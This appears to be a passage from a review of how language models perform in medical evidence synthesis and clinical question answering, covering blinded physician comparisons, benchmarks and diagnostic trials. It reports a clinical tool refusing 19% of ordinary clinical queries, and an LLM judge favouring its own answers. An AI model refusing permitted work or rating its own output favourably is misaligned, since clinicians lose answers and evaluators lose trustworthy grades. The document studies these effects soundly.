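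A system called otto-SR did much better at the more routine parts of the work. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025), Cao, Arora and colleagues compared it with the usual arrangement in which two people check each other:

| Task | otto-SR | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Share of eligible studies found in screening | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Share of ineligible studies rejected | 97.9% | 98.1% |
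| Accuracy in extracting data | 93.1% | 79.7% |

The team then used otto-SR to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews in two days. It wrongly excluded a median of zero eligible studies per review and found a median of two that the original authors had probably missed. With the additional data, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and another lost one.

Those figures depend on how the researchers judged errors. When otto-SR's extracted data differed from the original authors', reviewers chose between the two versions without knowing which was which. This is fairer than counting every difference from the published review as a mistake, which would have penalised otto-SR for finding studies that people had overlooked. But it can't reveal mistakes that the system and the authors both made. A count of errors also doesn't show how serious they are, because leaving out one large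 trial can change a conclusion while ten small slips may not.

It is hard to say how much inference the system did. It interpreted many papers correctly, which a search engine cannot do. But people had already chosen and written the review questions and set the criteria for including studies, and a standard formula combined the numbers.

The leading models of late 2026 still have trouble when the relevant information is scattered and the task is less standardised. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* tests whether they can combine information from long, fragmented medical records, as professionals do when they review insurance claims. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest pass rate, 43.9%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 41.7%. The test mostly measures how well models read and combine information, because the records are not published literature that they could have memorised.

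### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

A systematic review combines studies of the same question. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson combined studies of different questions, and arrived at a treatment that nobody had proposed. His paper, *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, concerned a condition in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow sharply in the cold. The argument has three steps:

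- A–B: Fish oil makes blood less viscous and makes platelets, the cells that start clots, less likely to clump together.
- B–C: People with Raynaud's disease tend to have unusually viscous blood and platelets that clump easily.
- A–C: Fish oil might therefore help people with Raynaud's disease.

The first two statements were both in print, but in separate groups of articles that hardly ever cited each other. No article connected fish oil with Raynaud's disease, so a search for the two together would have found nothing useful. That makes this a good example of inference.

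The conclusion does not necessarily follow, because viscous blood might be a result of Raynaud's disease rather than a cause, in which case thinning it would not reduce the attacks. In 1989, DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah tested fish oil in a controlled trial with 32 patients. Patients with Raynaud's disease alone could tolerate cold for longer, but those who had it because of another illness did not benefit. The trial supports the conclusion but was too small to prove it.

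Computers can easily produce chains like Swanson's. If a substance affects 200 things in the body and each is connected with 200 diseases, there are 40,000 possible chains, most of them false or trivial. Choosing one worth testing is the difficult part, and Swanson did that himself. He and Neil Smalheiser later built software called Arrowsmith that listed possible connections for a person to judge.

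Asking one of today's LLMs to rediscover the link would be pointless, because its training data includes decades of articles about Swanson. A fair test would be to train a model only on papers published before a certain date and see whether it could predict later discoveries. Researchers would still have to check that nobody had suggested the connection earlier in different words.

### Ripasudil for macular degeneration

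FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation, built Robin to read the literature, propose experiments and analyse the results. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked the system for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness.

Robin suggested helping cells at the back of the eye clear away worn-out pieces of light-sensitive cells, and listed drugs that might do this. People tested some of them on retinal cells in the laboratory. One drug that worked blocks an enzyme called Rho kinase. Robin analysed the data, proposed a follow-up experiment and suggested more drugs. The best of these was ripasudil, another Rho kinase blocker, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

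The reasoning has the same form as Swanson's. Ripasudil helps retinal cells clear waste (A–B), and poor clearance may contribute to macular degeneration (B–C), so ripasudil might treat it (A–C). Robin did not get the first link from reading alone, since laboratory experiments had to confirm it. The second link is still a theory. The experiments used cells in a dish, so they do not show that ripasudil would preserve patients' sight.

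Ghareeb and colleagues wrote that nobody had previously proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration. The general idea was less new, because a 2015 study of immune cells by Zandi and colleagues had connected the disease with Rho kinase, which ripasudil inhibits. Robin may have built on that connection or reached its proposal independently. People chose the disease and did all the laboratory work, but Robin supplied the hypotheses and the analysis, a much larger part than Arrowsmith played.

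### Google's AI co-scientist

*Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system. Several copies of Google's Gemini 2.0 propose hypotheses, criticise them and compare them in a tournament, and the system then revises the winners. Researchers tested its suggestions in three areas.

The system proposed existing drugs that might be useful against acute myeloid leukaemia. Experts chose some of them to test, and several slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in the laboratory. Many drugs kill cancer cells in a dish and then fail in patients, so this is an early result.

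The system suggested targets for treating liver scarring, and some drugs aimed at them reduced scarring in small clusters of lab-grown liver tissue. However, the immunologist Steven O'Reilly told New Scientist that these drugs were already well known to reduce scarring. If so, the experiment confirmed that they work in this tissue, but the system may have found the targets in existing articles.

The third case concerned how certain pieces of DNA, which can carry antibiotic resistance, spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had found, but not published, that the DNA picks up tails from different viruses, which let it enter different bacteria. The system ranked this explanation first after two days, while the team's research had taken about ten years.

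The comparison with ten years is misleading, because most of that time went into experiments and the system did none. New Scientist reported that the material given to the system included a 2023 paper by the team about how this DNA takes tails from viruses. The researchers had assumed it could use only tails from viruses infecting the same cell. The system may have had an insight they missed, or it may just have overlooked the assumption that was holding them back. Penadés said the pieces had all been published separately and the system had put them together.

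That would still be inference in Swanson's sense, though with a short final step and with people choosing one of the main sources. The best feature of this case as a test is the unpublished answer, which the system could not have looked up and which provided an independent reference standard. But one question can't show how often such a system is right.

### The minimum design for a claim of inference

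An experiment can separate the three explanations if it controls both facts and the conclusion. Take a new antibiotic that blocks an enzyme and a new heart drug that depends on the same enzyme. Both drugs could be invented, or so recent that the model cannot have met them in training. The model has to say whether they are safe together, and the researchers vary what it can read:

| Documents given to the model | If it only looks things up | If it remembers the answer | If it infers the answer |
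|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| Only the first fact | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| Only the second fact | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| Both facts, in separate documents | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| A document that states the conclusion | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Only the fourth row separates inference from lookup, and the first three are needed to rule out memory. A model might also guess that new drugs are usually dangerous together, so the researchers should change one of the facts, for example by making the antibiotic speed up the enzyme. The correct answer is then that the heart drug will be too weak, and a model that uses both facts should change its answer to match.

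A convincing study would also need the following:

- Many questions of different kinds, with irrelevant documents mixed in, so that neither a lucky guess nor one familiar pattern could explain the results.
- A separate check that the model understands each fact.
- A program that only matches text, and doctors who answer the same questions from the same documents.
- Judges who do not know which answers came from the model.

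If researchers claim that a system found a new medical hypothesis through its own reading, the system should also have to find the documents itself. Someone who has not seen its proposal should search for earlier versions of the idea, and the researchers should publish their complete instructions to the system along with the proposals they rejected. Laboratory tests are still necessary to find out whether the hypothesis is true, but they can't establish whether the system inferred it, because a system could copy a true hypothesis or reason well and still reach a false one.

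## Blinded comparisons of general models with clinical reference tools

Doctors choosing an AI assistant mostly want to know which product gives better answers, however it produces them. In June 2026 two research groups published studies in which physicians judged answers without knowing which system had written them. One group, at the New York hospital system NYU Langone Health, found that general models did better than clinical reference tools, while the other, led from the University of California, San Francisco, found the opposite.

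The dispute centres on OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which are both retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems. OpenEvidence is free for verified US clinicians, who see advertisements, and physicians ask it more than a million questions a day. UpToDate Expert AI belongs to Wolters Kluwer Health and costs an individual about $699 a year.

### General models ahead at NYU Langone

Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues posted the first version of the NYU study, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, in December 2025. The final version, *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, appeared in Nature Medicine on 12 June 2026 and compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with the two clinical tools.

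On 500 exam questions from MedQA, Gemini got 97.4% right and OpenEvidence 89.6%. The study also used 500 items from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 realistic conversations about health. The system replies to the user's last message, and an LLM marks the reply against criteria that physicians helped develop. GPT-5.2 had the highest score on the HealthBench items.

The most informative part of the study used 100 queries that clinicians had typed into the hospital's private GPT system during their work. Twelve physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, with three of them rating each answer. The team added Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results, as a baseline. The journal's published *Peer Review File* gives the results:

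| System | Average rating | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1% to 3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 1% to 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 1% to 3% |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 6% |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 1% to 3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 19% |

The clinical tools did no better than Google's AI Overview, a free search feature. AI Overview also comes from a general-purpose company and draws on the open web, so its low score suggests that being general was not enough to do well.

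UpToDate's refusals may account for much of its low average. If every refusal received the lowest mark, its average on the queries it answered would be about 3.7, level with the general models. The raters' written comments on low-scoring answers also suggest this. Excluding refusals, the team categorised 20 complaints about UpToDate, 21 about GPT-5.2 and 52 about OpenEvidence. Whether a refusal deserves a low mark depends on the query, since a doctor may be better off with no answer than with a poor one.

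OpenEvidence scored lowest on clarity, at 2.84, and the NYU team concluded that "its weakness was communication, not knowledge". The comments only partly support this conclusion. Thirteen were about disorganised answers, but 15 were about incomplete clinical content and 12 were about the omission of something important for safety. GPT-5.2 received eight and four comments in those last two categories. Comments were optional, so these counts are a rough guide.

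The physicians often disagreed about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.10 to 0.20. Ratings easily fall within one point of each other on a four-point scale when most marks are 3 or 4, so the team's observation that 89% to 95% of pairs did so is weak evidence of agreement. The better reason to trust the overall result is that all 12 physicians, taken separately, ranked the general models above the clinical tools. Each rated about 25 answers per system, enough for much of the disagreement over single answers to average out.

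The study found no significant difference between systems in harmful content or hallucinations (invented statements). This is weak evidence that they are equally safe, because a system that gave no harmful answers to 100 queries could still give them about 3% of the time.

### The reviewers' objections

The first version of the study had no physician ratings. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, was the only judge on HealthBench, OpenAI's own benchmark, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored highest. One of the two peer reviewers called this circular. The NYU team then added the hospital queries and replaced GPT-4.1 with a panel of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewer objected that these models were grading their own answers, and the team agreed to treat the physicians' ratings as the main evidence and HealthBench as supplementary.

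Both reviewers also worried about contamination, because MedQA and HealthBench are public. The hospital queries are a good answer to that objection, since nobody had published them.

The team had a weaker answer to the complaint that it used the general models through programming interfaces (APIs) but typed the questions for the clinical tools into a browser. A browser version may have hidden instructions or cut its answers short. The team replied that the clinical tools offered no API. It also declined the reviewer's suggestion to match the length and format of the answers, because doctors using the products see those differences too. That is reasonable for a comparison of products, but makes it harder to tell why one product did better.

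Another problem is that the team put the exam and HealthBench questions to OpenEvidence in September 2025 and to UpToDate in November, but updated the general models to versions available in February 2026. Gemini's 7.8-point lead on the exam is therefore over a version of OpenEvidence from five months earlier. The team put the hospital queries to every system in February.

### How the companies responded

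UpToDate criticised the study's "limited, non-reproducible sample and lack of a rigorous clinical reference standard", as Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports. Both points are fair. The NYU team released its rubric and some sample queries but not the full set, and the ratings were opinions that nobody checked against an independent answer. Peter Bonis, the chief medical officer at Wolters Kluwer Health, added that LLM judges "tend to reward family resemblance", according to Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*

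In May, Wolters Kluwer (2026) published a validation framework under which UpToDate's Expert AI achieved "99.9% clinical alignment" on more than 15,000 criteria. This evidence has a similar weakness to OpenAI's HealthBench results, because Wolters Kluwer set the criteria for its own product.

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology. It alleged that the NYU researchers had asked for API access to power a competing in-house system and had published the paper after the company declined. Eric Oermann, the senior author, said the team had disclosed its relevant interests and stood by the results. The allegation is a good reason to want a replication by people with no product of their own, though it does not show that any rating was wrong.

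### Physicians who preferred OpenEvidence

Three days after the NYU paper came out, OpenEvidence contacted another group of researchers and proposed a new comparison. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, used 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence in one week of June. The 149 raters were practising physicians who each saw questions from their own specialty. They compared two unlabelled answers at a time and said which was better, or that the two were about equal.

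The main result is a win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost:

| Measure | OpenEvidence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −21.1 | −1.5 | −2.1 |
| Clinical utility | +29.6 | −19.4 | −13.7 | +3.5 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −22.1 | −14.1 | −2.7 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | −30.2 | −3.8 | +3.1 |
| Verifiability | +26.2 | −18.0 | −8.6 | +0.5 |

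The 24.7-point lead measures how much more often physicians favoured OpenEvidence's answers, not how much more often those answers were right. Against GPT-5.5, for example, physicians rated OpenEvidence more accurate in 45.0% of comparisons, GPT-5.5 more accurate in 14.7%, and the two about equal in the rest. Many preferences were slight, and when Feng and colleagues counted only answers rated "much better", OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy fell to 9.6 points.

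The physicians took a median of about two minutes to read both answers and rate them on five measures, which left little time to look anything up. Their accuracy ratings therefore measure how accurate an answer seemed to a specialist. The raters in the main analysis judged source quality without seeing any citations, so they must have relied on sources mentioned in the text or on a general impression. When other physicians saw the citations, OpenEvidence's lead on source quality grew to 59.3 points.

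### Why the two studies disagree

| | NYU study | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world questions | 100 from a hospital's GPT system | 620 from OpenEvidence |
| Raters | 12, with no known matching by specialty | 149, matched by specialty |
| Scoring | Each answer alone, from 1 to 4 | Two answers side by side |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
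| OpenEvidence | September 2025 and February 2026, by browser | June 2026, by API |
| Web search for general models | On | On |
| Answer length | Not matched | Similar, except that GPT-5.5 was usually shorter |
| OpenEvidence's part | None | Supplied questions, ran the survey, paid raters |

Each study took its real-world questions from users of the kind of product that won. Doctors may learn which questions a tool answers well and bring it those, and OpenEvidence has tuned its product for the people who use it. Oermann told Palmer that the NYU queries tended to be short and that those in the other study were far longer. That is hard to reconcile with the 20 randomly chosen examples that Feng and colleagues print, none of which is longer than a sentence. One asks what size separates a pulmonary nodule from a pulmonary mass.

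The source of the questions can't fully explain the conflicting results, though. Feng and colleagues also used 187 questions from HealthBench, and physicians still preferred OpenEvidence on all five measures, by 14.1 points on accuracy, whereas the general models had done better on HealthBench in the NYU study. Feng and colleagues had physicians compare answers side by side, while the NYU study used LLMs to mark them against written criteria. OpenEvidence had also had nine months to improve between the two studies.

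Differences between the general models do not explain the reversal. Both studies included Gemini 3.1 Pro, which beat OpenEvidence in February and lost to it in June, and the GPT and Claude models that lost in June were newer than those that had won. Nor does access to search, because both teams let the general models search the web. OpenEvidence itself may have changed, but it has no public version numbers, so outsiders can't tell by how much. The teams also obtained its answers in different ways, which may matter. Feng and colleagues used the API because copying from the website can spoil the formatting or cut off text. The NYU team had to copy from the website, which might have contributed to the low marks for clarity.

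Physicians in the June study evidently favoured longer answers. On accuracy, OpenEvidence led by 35.9 points when its answer was the longer of the two and still led by 17.2 when it was the shorter. Claude led by 7.1 points when its answer was longer and trailed by 20.9 when it was shorter.

OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, emailed the surveys and paid the physicians, which is a reason for caution. But none of the authors works for the company, and Feng analysed the results without knowing which system was which. Of the 12,000 physicians contacted, only 1.8% responded, and about half of those who took part had OpenEvidence accounts. Users favoured it more, but non-users also preferred it, by 22.6 points on accuracy. The raters agreed with each other only modestly, as at NYU.

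The larger study has better raters, and its questions, answers and ratings are public. It is good evidence that specialists prefer OpenEvidence for the kind of question people already ask it. To find out whether the questions or the scoring caused the reversal, researchers would need to score answers to both sets of questions using both methods, with the same version of each system.

### LLMs as judges of medical answers

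Feng and colleagues also had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 judge the same pairs of answers. The models generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but not about the order of the others. GPT-5.5 was noticeably biased toward its own answers, which the physicians had ranked last.

The study used Kendall's tau to measure how closely two judges' rankings of the four systems agreed. Four systems make six pairs. To calculate tau, subtract the number of pairs the judges put in opposite orders from the number they put in the same order, then divide the result by six. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. A judge who picks the right winner but reverses the other three systems gets (3 − 3) ÷ 6, or 0. Averaged over the five measures, tau was 0.467 for Gemini, 0.267 for Claude and −0.200 for GPT-5.5. A jury combining the three models scored −0.067,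 so it was less reliable than either Gemini or Claude alone.

These results support the reviewer's worry about models marking their own answers in the NYU study. They also suggest that favouritism was probably not the only reason OpenEvidence did badly on HealthBench, since LLM judges mostly ranked it first in June. Those judges had little room to reason before answering, and more careful judges might do better.

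Physicians' time is expensive, so the demand for automatic judges will continue. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes juries of LLMs to grade medical answers for several kinds of harm, because physician annotation is hard to scale. Such a jury first needs testing against physicians' judgements on the full ranking, because it can agree with them on the top system and still disagree widely about the rest.

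### A benchmark of harmful advice

*First, do NOHARM* (2025) measures how often a system's advice could seriously hurt someone. Its 1,100 tasks are based on real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. Experts rated 4,249 possible actions for their potential to help or harm, with an average of three ratings each. A system makes an error if it recommends a harmful action or leaves out an important one.

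An update in July 2026 covered 20 LLMs and four clinical tools, from OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health. According to Palmer, the clinical tools made errors that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. The differences among the four clinical tools were not statistically significant.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. This may be why the NYU study found no difference in harm, since its raters flagged harmful content, and an answer that omits an urgent test contains nothing harmful to flag. The NYU study also had far fewer questions. The benchmark is the strongest evidence that clinical tools have a safety advantage, but it covers only companies that agreed to give access, and UpToDate is not among them.

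### Treatment plans for breast cancer

Freudenberg, Knitza and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, compared ChatGPT-5 Thinking with OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed, a German retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system certified as a medical device in the European Union. A commission of the German Society for Gynecology and Obstetrics initiated the study, and the authors work at universities and hospitals. In late summer 2025, each system wrote a treatment plan for each of 20 fictitious patients. Seven specialists from seven university hospitals rated the plans without knowing which system had written them.

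| | ChatGPT-5 Thinking | OpenEvidence | Prof. Valmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ratings on six measures, out of 5 | 4.2 to 4.4 | 2.5 to 2.9 | 2.3 to 2.6 |
| Average length in words | 927 | 322 | 419 |
| Average time in seconds | 159 | 9 | 35 |

The specialists put ChatGPT first in 135 of 140 rankings. This result was far more one-sided than in either June study, and the specialists also agreed with each other more than the raters in those studies did. But ChatGPT's plans were nearly three times as long as OpenEvidence's, and the specialists always saw the three answers in the same order, so they may have come to expect the best one in a particular position. The researchers had also removed all citations to hide which tool wrote each answer, which took away one of the clinical tools' main advantages.

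A system that spends two and a half minutes on a detailed answer has an advantage when the task is a full treatment plan. OpenEvidence replied in nine seconds, which suits a doctor who wants to check something between patients. The kind of task seems to matter, because an earlier rheumatology study of the same three systems, cited by Freudenberg and colleagues, found broadly similar diagnostic accuracy. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a Boston research centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case.

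Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined all 4,979 references that OpenEvidence gave in response to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. They did not test whether the references supported the claims, which is harder to check and matters more to a doctor who relies on them.

### Doctorina

Doctorina is an AI system that interviews patients, so it is not a reference tool, but its makers have published more about what is inside it. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026) tested Doctorina and eight physicians in May 2026, then four general models in August. The study had no external grant, and six of its nine authors hold posts at Doctorina or helped to develop the system.

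The researchers used 150 invented primary care cases in Polish. Each began with a short complaint, and the system or physician had to question a simulated patient before giving a diagnosis and a plan. Doctorina's main diagnosis matched the reference in 82.0% of cases, compared with 78.7% for Kimi K3, 74.0% for Claude Opus 5, 70.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 66.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 57.0% for the physicians. Each physician did 30 cases in a single session of about six hours, had to type their questions and had nothing to consult, so the physicians' score probably understates how well they do in a clinic.

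Doctorina's lead over Kimi was small enough to be due to chance, and Claude had slightly higher ratings for tests and treatment. In a second run, Doctorina's lead over Claude in diagnosis could also have been due to chance, and its treatment plans were significantly worse than Claude's.

The comparison with the general models was not blinded, so reviewers could see which system had produced each answer. The general models' answers were also reviewed separately and later. Those models had only a one-line instruction, "Pretend you're a doctor and consult a patient", while Doctorina had detailed instructions and several specialised components.

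Those components run on OpenAI models, mainly o3 and GPT-5, both from 2025. Doctorina still beat OpenAI's much newer GPT-5.6 Sol by 11.3 points. If the result holds up under blinding, it shows how much a good harness can add to an older model. However, o3 also played the simulated patient, so the same model was on both sides of Doctorina's consultations, and nobody knows whether that helped. Nkansah and colleagues did not test the underlying models without the harness, which would have been the most direct way to measure its contribution.

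### Every system contained an LLM

The NYU result does not show that reasoning beats looking things up, although some readers took it that way, and the June reversal does not show the opposite. One of the NYU study's reviewers pointed out that OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are "LLMs at their core", and asked for a title that would not suggest otherwise. The general models could also search the web. In both June studies, every system could therefore combine retrieved documents with an LLM's ability to draw conclusions from them.

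The products differ in their LLMs, documents, search methods, instructions and response times. The makers of OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI keep most of this secret, so a difference in ratings could come from any of these. A low score for OpenEvidence might reflect a search that fetched the wrong passages, a weaker LLM or an instruction to be brief, and only the last would be easy to fix.

For the same reason, these studies are a poor test of the claim by Goldfeder and colleagues that specialised systems will outperform general ones. OpenEvidence is more specialised than ChatGPT, but unlike a single-purpose system such as IDx-DR, it answers questions from dozens of fields of medicine and depends on an LLM that can handle ordinary language. When OpenEvidence performs better, the reason may be a general ability that its developers have adapted well.

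Researchers could learn more by changing one part at a time, for instance by giving OpenEvidence's documents to several LLMs, or giving one LLM several collections of documents. To compare any of these products with pure retrieval, they would also need a tool such as PubMed, which returns search results without writing an answer. Raters would recognise a list of search results, so blinding would fail. In a fairer design, doctors would answer the same questions with each tool, and judges would mark the answers without knowing which tool the doctors had used.

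## General models in trials with doctors and patients

*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) came close to this design. Twenty American internal medicine doctors diagnosed difficult cases with different tools, and specialists rated the results without knowing which tool each doctor had used. One group had only search engines and reference works, so the experiment compares an LLM fairly directly with retrieval-only tools.

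### Doctors with a search engine or a model

The 302 cases came from a *New England Journal of Medicine* series of real diagnostic puzzles, in which a laboratory examination confirms the final diagnosis. Two doctors read each case and listed up to ten possible diagnoses without help. One then revised the list using any search tool or reference work, most often UpToDate, Google or PubMed. The other could use these and also AMIE, a Google LLM with extra training on medical questions, conversations and records.

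| | Correct diagnosis in the list | Correct diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without help | 33.6% | 15.9% |
| Doctors with search | 44.4% | 24.3% |
| Doctors with AMIE | 51.7% | 25.2% |
| AMIE alone | 59.1% | 29.2% |

Doctors using AMIE added the correct diagnosis to 73 lists, compared with 37 for doctors using search, and each group dropped it from about a dozen. But doctors using AMIE ranked the correct diagnosis first only slightly more often than those using search. AMIE mainly gave doctors possibilities they had not thought of, and they still had to pick the right one.

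AMIE answered from the case and its own weights, so its advantage did not come from retrieving better documents. It might have memorised some of the published cases, but it still listed the correct diagnosis for 55.4% of the 56 cases whose text did not overlap with its training data. The doctors said searching became difficult when they did not know where to start. AMIE had an advantage over search tools here because doctors could start with the whole case instead of having to write a good query.

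Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested an ordinary chatbot in a similar way. In late 2023 they randomly assigned 50 doctors to work with their usual resources, such as UpToDate and Google, or with those resources plus GPT-4. Each doctor had an hour for up to six cases. The cases described real patients and had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have memorised them. Markers gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and sensible next steps.

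The median score was 74% with the usual resources and 76% with GPT-4 added. The estimated difference of 2 points had a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so GPT-4 may have helped a little or not at all. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases.

### The gap between the model and the doctor using it

In both experiments, doctors with a model did worse than the model by itself. McDuff and colleagues interviewed their doctors and suggested three reasons. Doctors tended to stick to their first list, which they had to write before seeing AMIE's answer. Their follow-up questions sometimes led AMIE towards a wrong diagnosis. The doctors also found it hard to know when to trust AMIE, because it did not make clear when its answers were uncertain.

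Goh and colleagues thought the doctors' prompts might have been the problem. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several rounds, while 16 of the 25 doctors with GPT-4 had used such a chatbot less than once a month or never. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the trial did not test any of the proposed explanations. The scoring may have contributed too, since it rewarded writing down every relevant finding, which GPT-4 can do in seconds but a doctor with an hour to spend would find tedious.

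A related trial suggests that the gap is not inevitable, because doctors using GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered questions about what to do next in five patient cases, again with or without GPT-4. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) later reported the median scores in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. Doctors scored 34% with their usual resources and 41% with GPT-4, while GPT-4 alone scored 42%.

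The same study tested a newer OpenAI model, o1-preview, on the five cases, and it scored 89%. No doctors used o1-preview in the study, so nobody knows how much of that improvement doctors would have gained from it.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

A patient at home has less medical knowledge than a doctor to check an answer against. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having the symptoms in one of ten scenarios, such as a student's sudden, very severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

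The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web before answering) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used internet search or their own knowledge. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

The models did very well when they received a full scenario directly, but much of that success disappeared in conversation:

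| Stage | Relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 90.8% to 99.2% |
| Conversation between model and participant | 65.7% to 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Less than 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users' answers were right, that means nearly half of the control group's were. The two groups did about equally well at deciding what to do next, with roughly 43% of answers correct.

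Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and more symptoms came up later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in almost the same words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A model typically suggested two or three conditions, only about a third of them correct, and participants were poor at choosing between them.

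The models' high scores on complete scenarios are consistent with this, since they show that a model can connect symptoms with a disease once somebody has collected the right symptoms. A doctor collects them by asking questions, and the models of 2024 often did not ask enough. People in the control group who searched the web drew their own conclusions, so their result does not show that search engines reason better than LLMs.

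The researchers then replaced the participants with LLMs playing patients. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results did not predict which scenarios people would find hard. This is a reason for caution about any consultation study in which software plays the patient, including Doctorina's. Bean and colleagues tested models that are now two years old and did not determine whether better models would close or widen the gap.

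### Emergency records, actors and simulated patients

Brodeur and colleagues came closer to real practice by using the records of 76 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They had two experienced doctors and OpenAI's o1, a general model with no special medical tuning, list possible diagnoses from the information available at three points in each patient's visit. Two other doctors rated the lists and could almost never tell which had come from a model.

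| Exact or very close diagnosis listed | On arrival | After the emergency doctor's assessment | On admission to a ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 67.1% | 72.4% | 81.6% |
| First doctor | 55.3% | 61.8% | 78.9% |
| Second doctor | 50.0% | 52.6% | 69.7% |

These records were messier than the case summaries in most earlier studies, so o1's lead is impressive, especially on arrival, when the least was known about the patients. But the comparison involved only two doctors, who worked from text and couldn't see how ill the patients looked, as they would in a real emergency department. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey also objected to a press release about doctors' "emergency room decisions", because o1 only gave second opinions on possible diagnoses, which nobody used to treat patients.

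On a separate set of teaching cases, o1-preview was not significantly better than doctors at listing the dangerous diagnoses that nobody should miss. Another study from April 2026 was less favourable to LLMs. It tested 21 general models on 29 standard cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. HealthDay (2026) reports that the models were good at the final diagnosis but worse at listing the alternatives. These findings could both be right, because a list can contain the correct diagnosis, which is what Brodeur and colleagues counted, and still omit other diseases that a careful doctor would want to rule out.

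In later work at Google, Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AMIE could look after a patient over several visits, in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*. Actors played patients in 100 invented cases, with three visits each. They typed messages to AMIE and to one of 21 primary care doctors without knowing which was which. This version of AMIE was a specially trained Gemini 1.5 Flash. One part of the system talked to the patient, while another read clinical guidelines and wrote the treatment plan. The doctors had the same guidelines.

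Specialists judged AMIE's overall plan appropriate in 95% to 98% of cases, depending on the visit, and the doctors' plans in 72% to 81%. AMIE's treatments were also much more precise, for instance in naming a drug, a dose and how long to take it. Some of the doctors' disadvantage came from the set-up, because they worked in Canada and India but had to follow British guidelines, and they had to type to patients instead of talking to them as they normally do.

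The same study included a test about medicines that bears on inference and retrieval. AMIE and the doctors answered questions first from memory and then with drug information available:

| Correct answers | From memory | With drug information |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE, easier questions | 52.8% | 73.8% |
| Doctors, easier questions | 46.5% | 67.4% |
| AMIE, harder questions | 50.6% | 57.9% |
| Doctors, harder questions | 41.5% | 47.8% |

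Documents helped a lot on the easier questions but much less on the harder ones. The doctors had the relevant drug label and still got more than half of the harder questions wrong, so they must have had trouble interpreting it. AMIE had to search for its information, so some of its errors could be retrieval failures.

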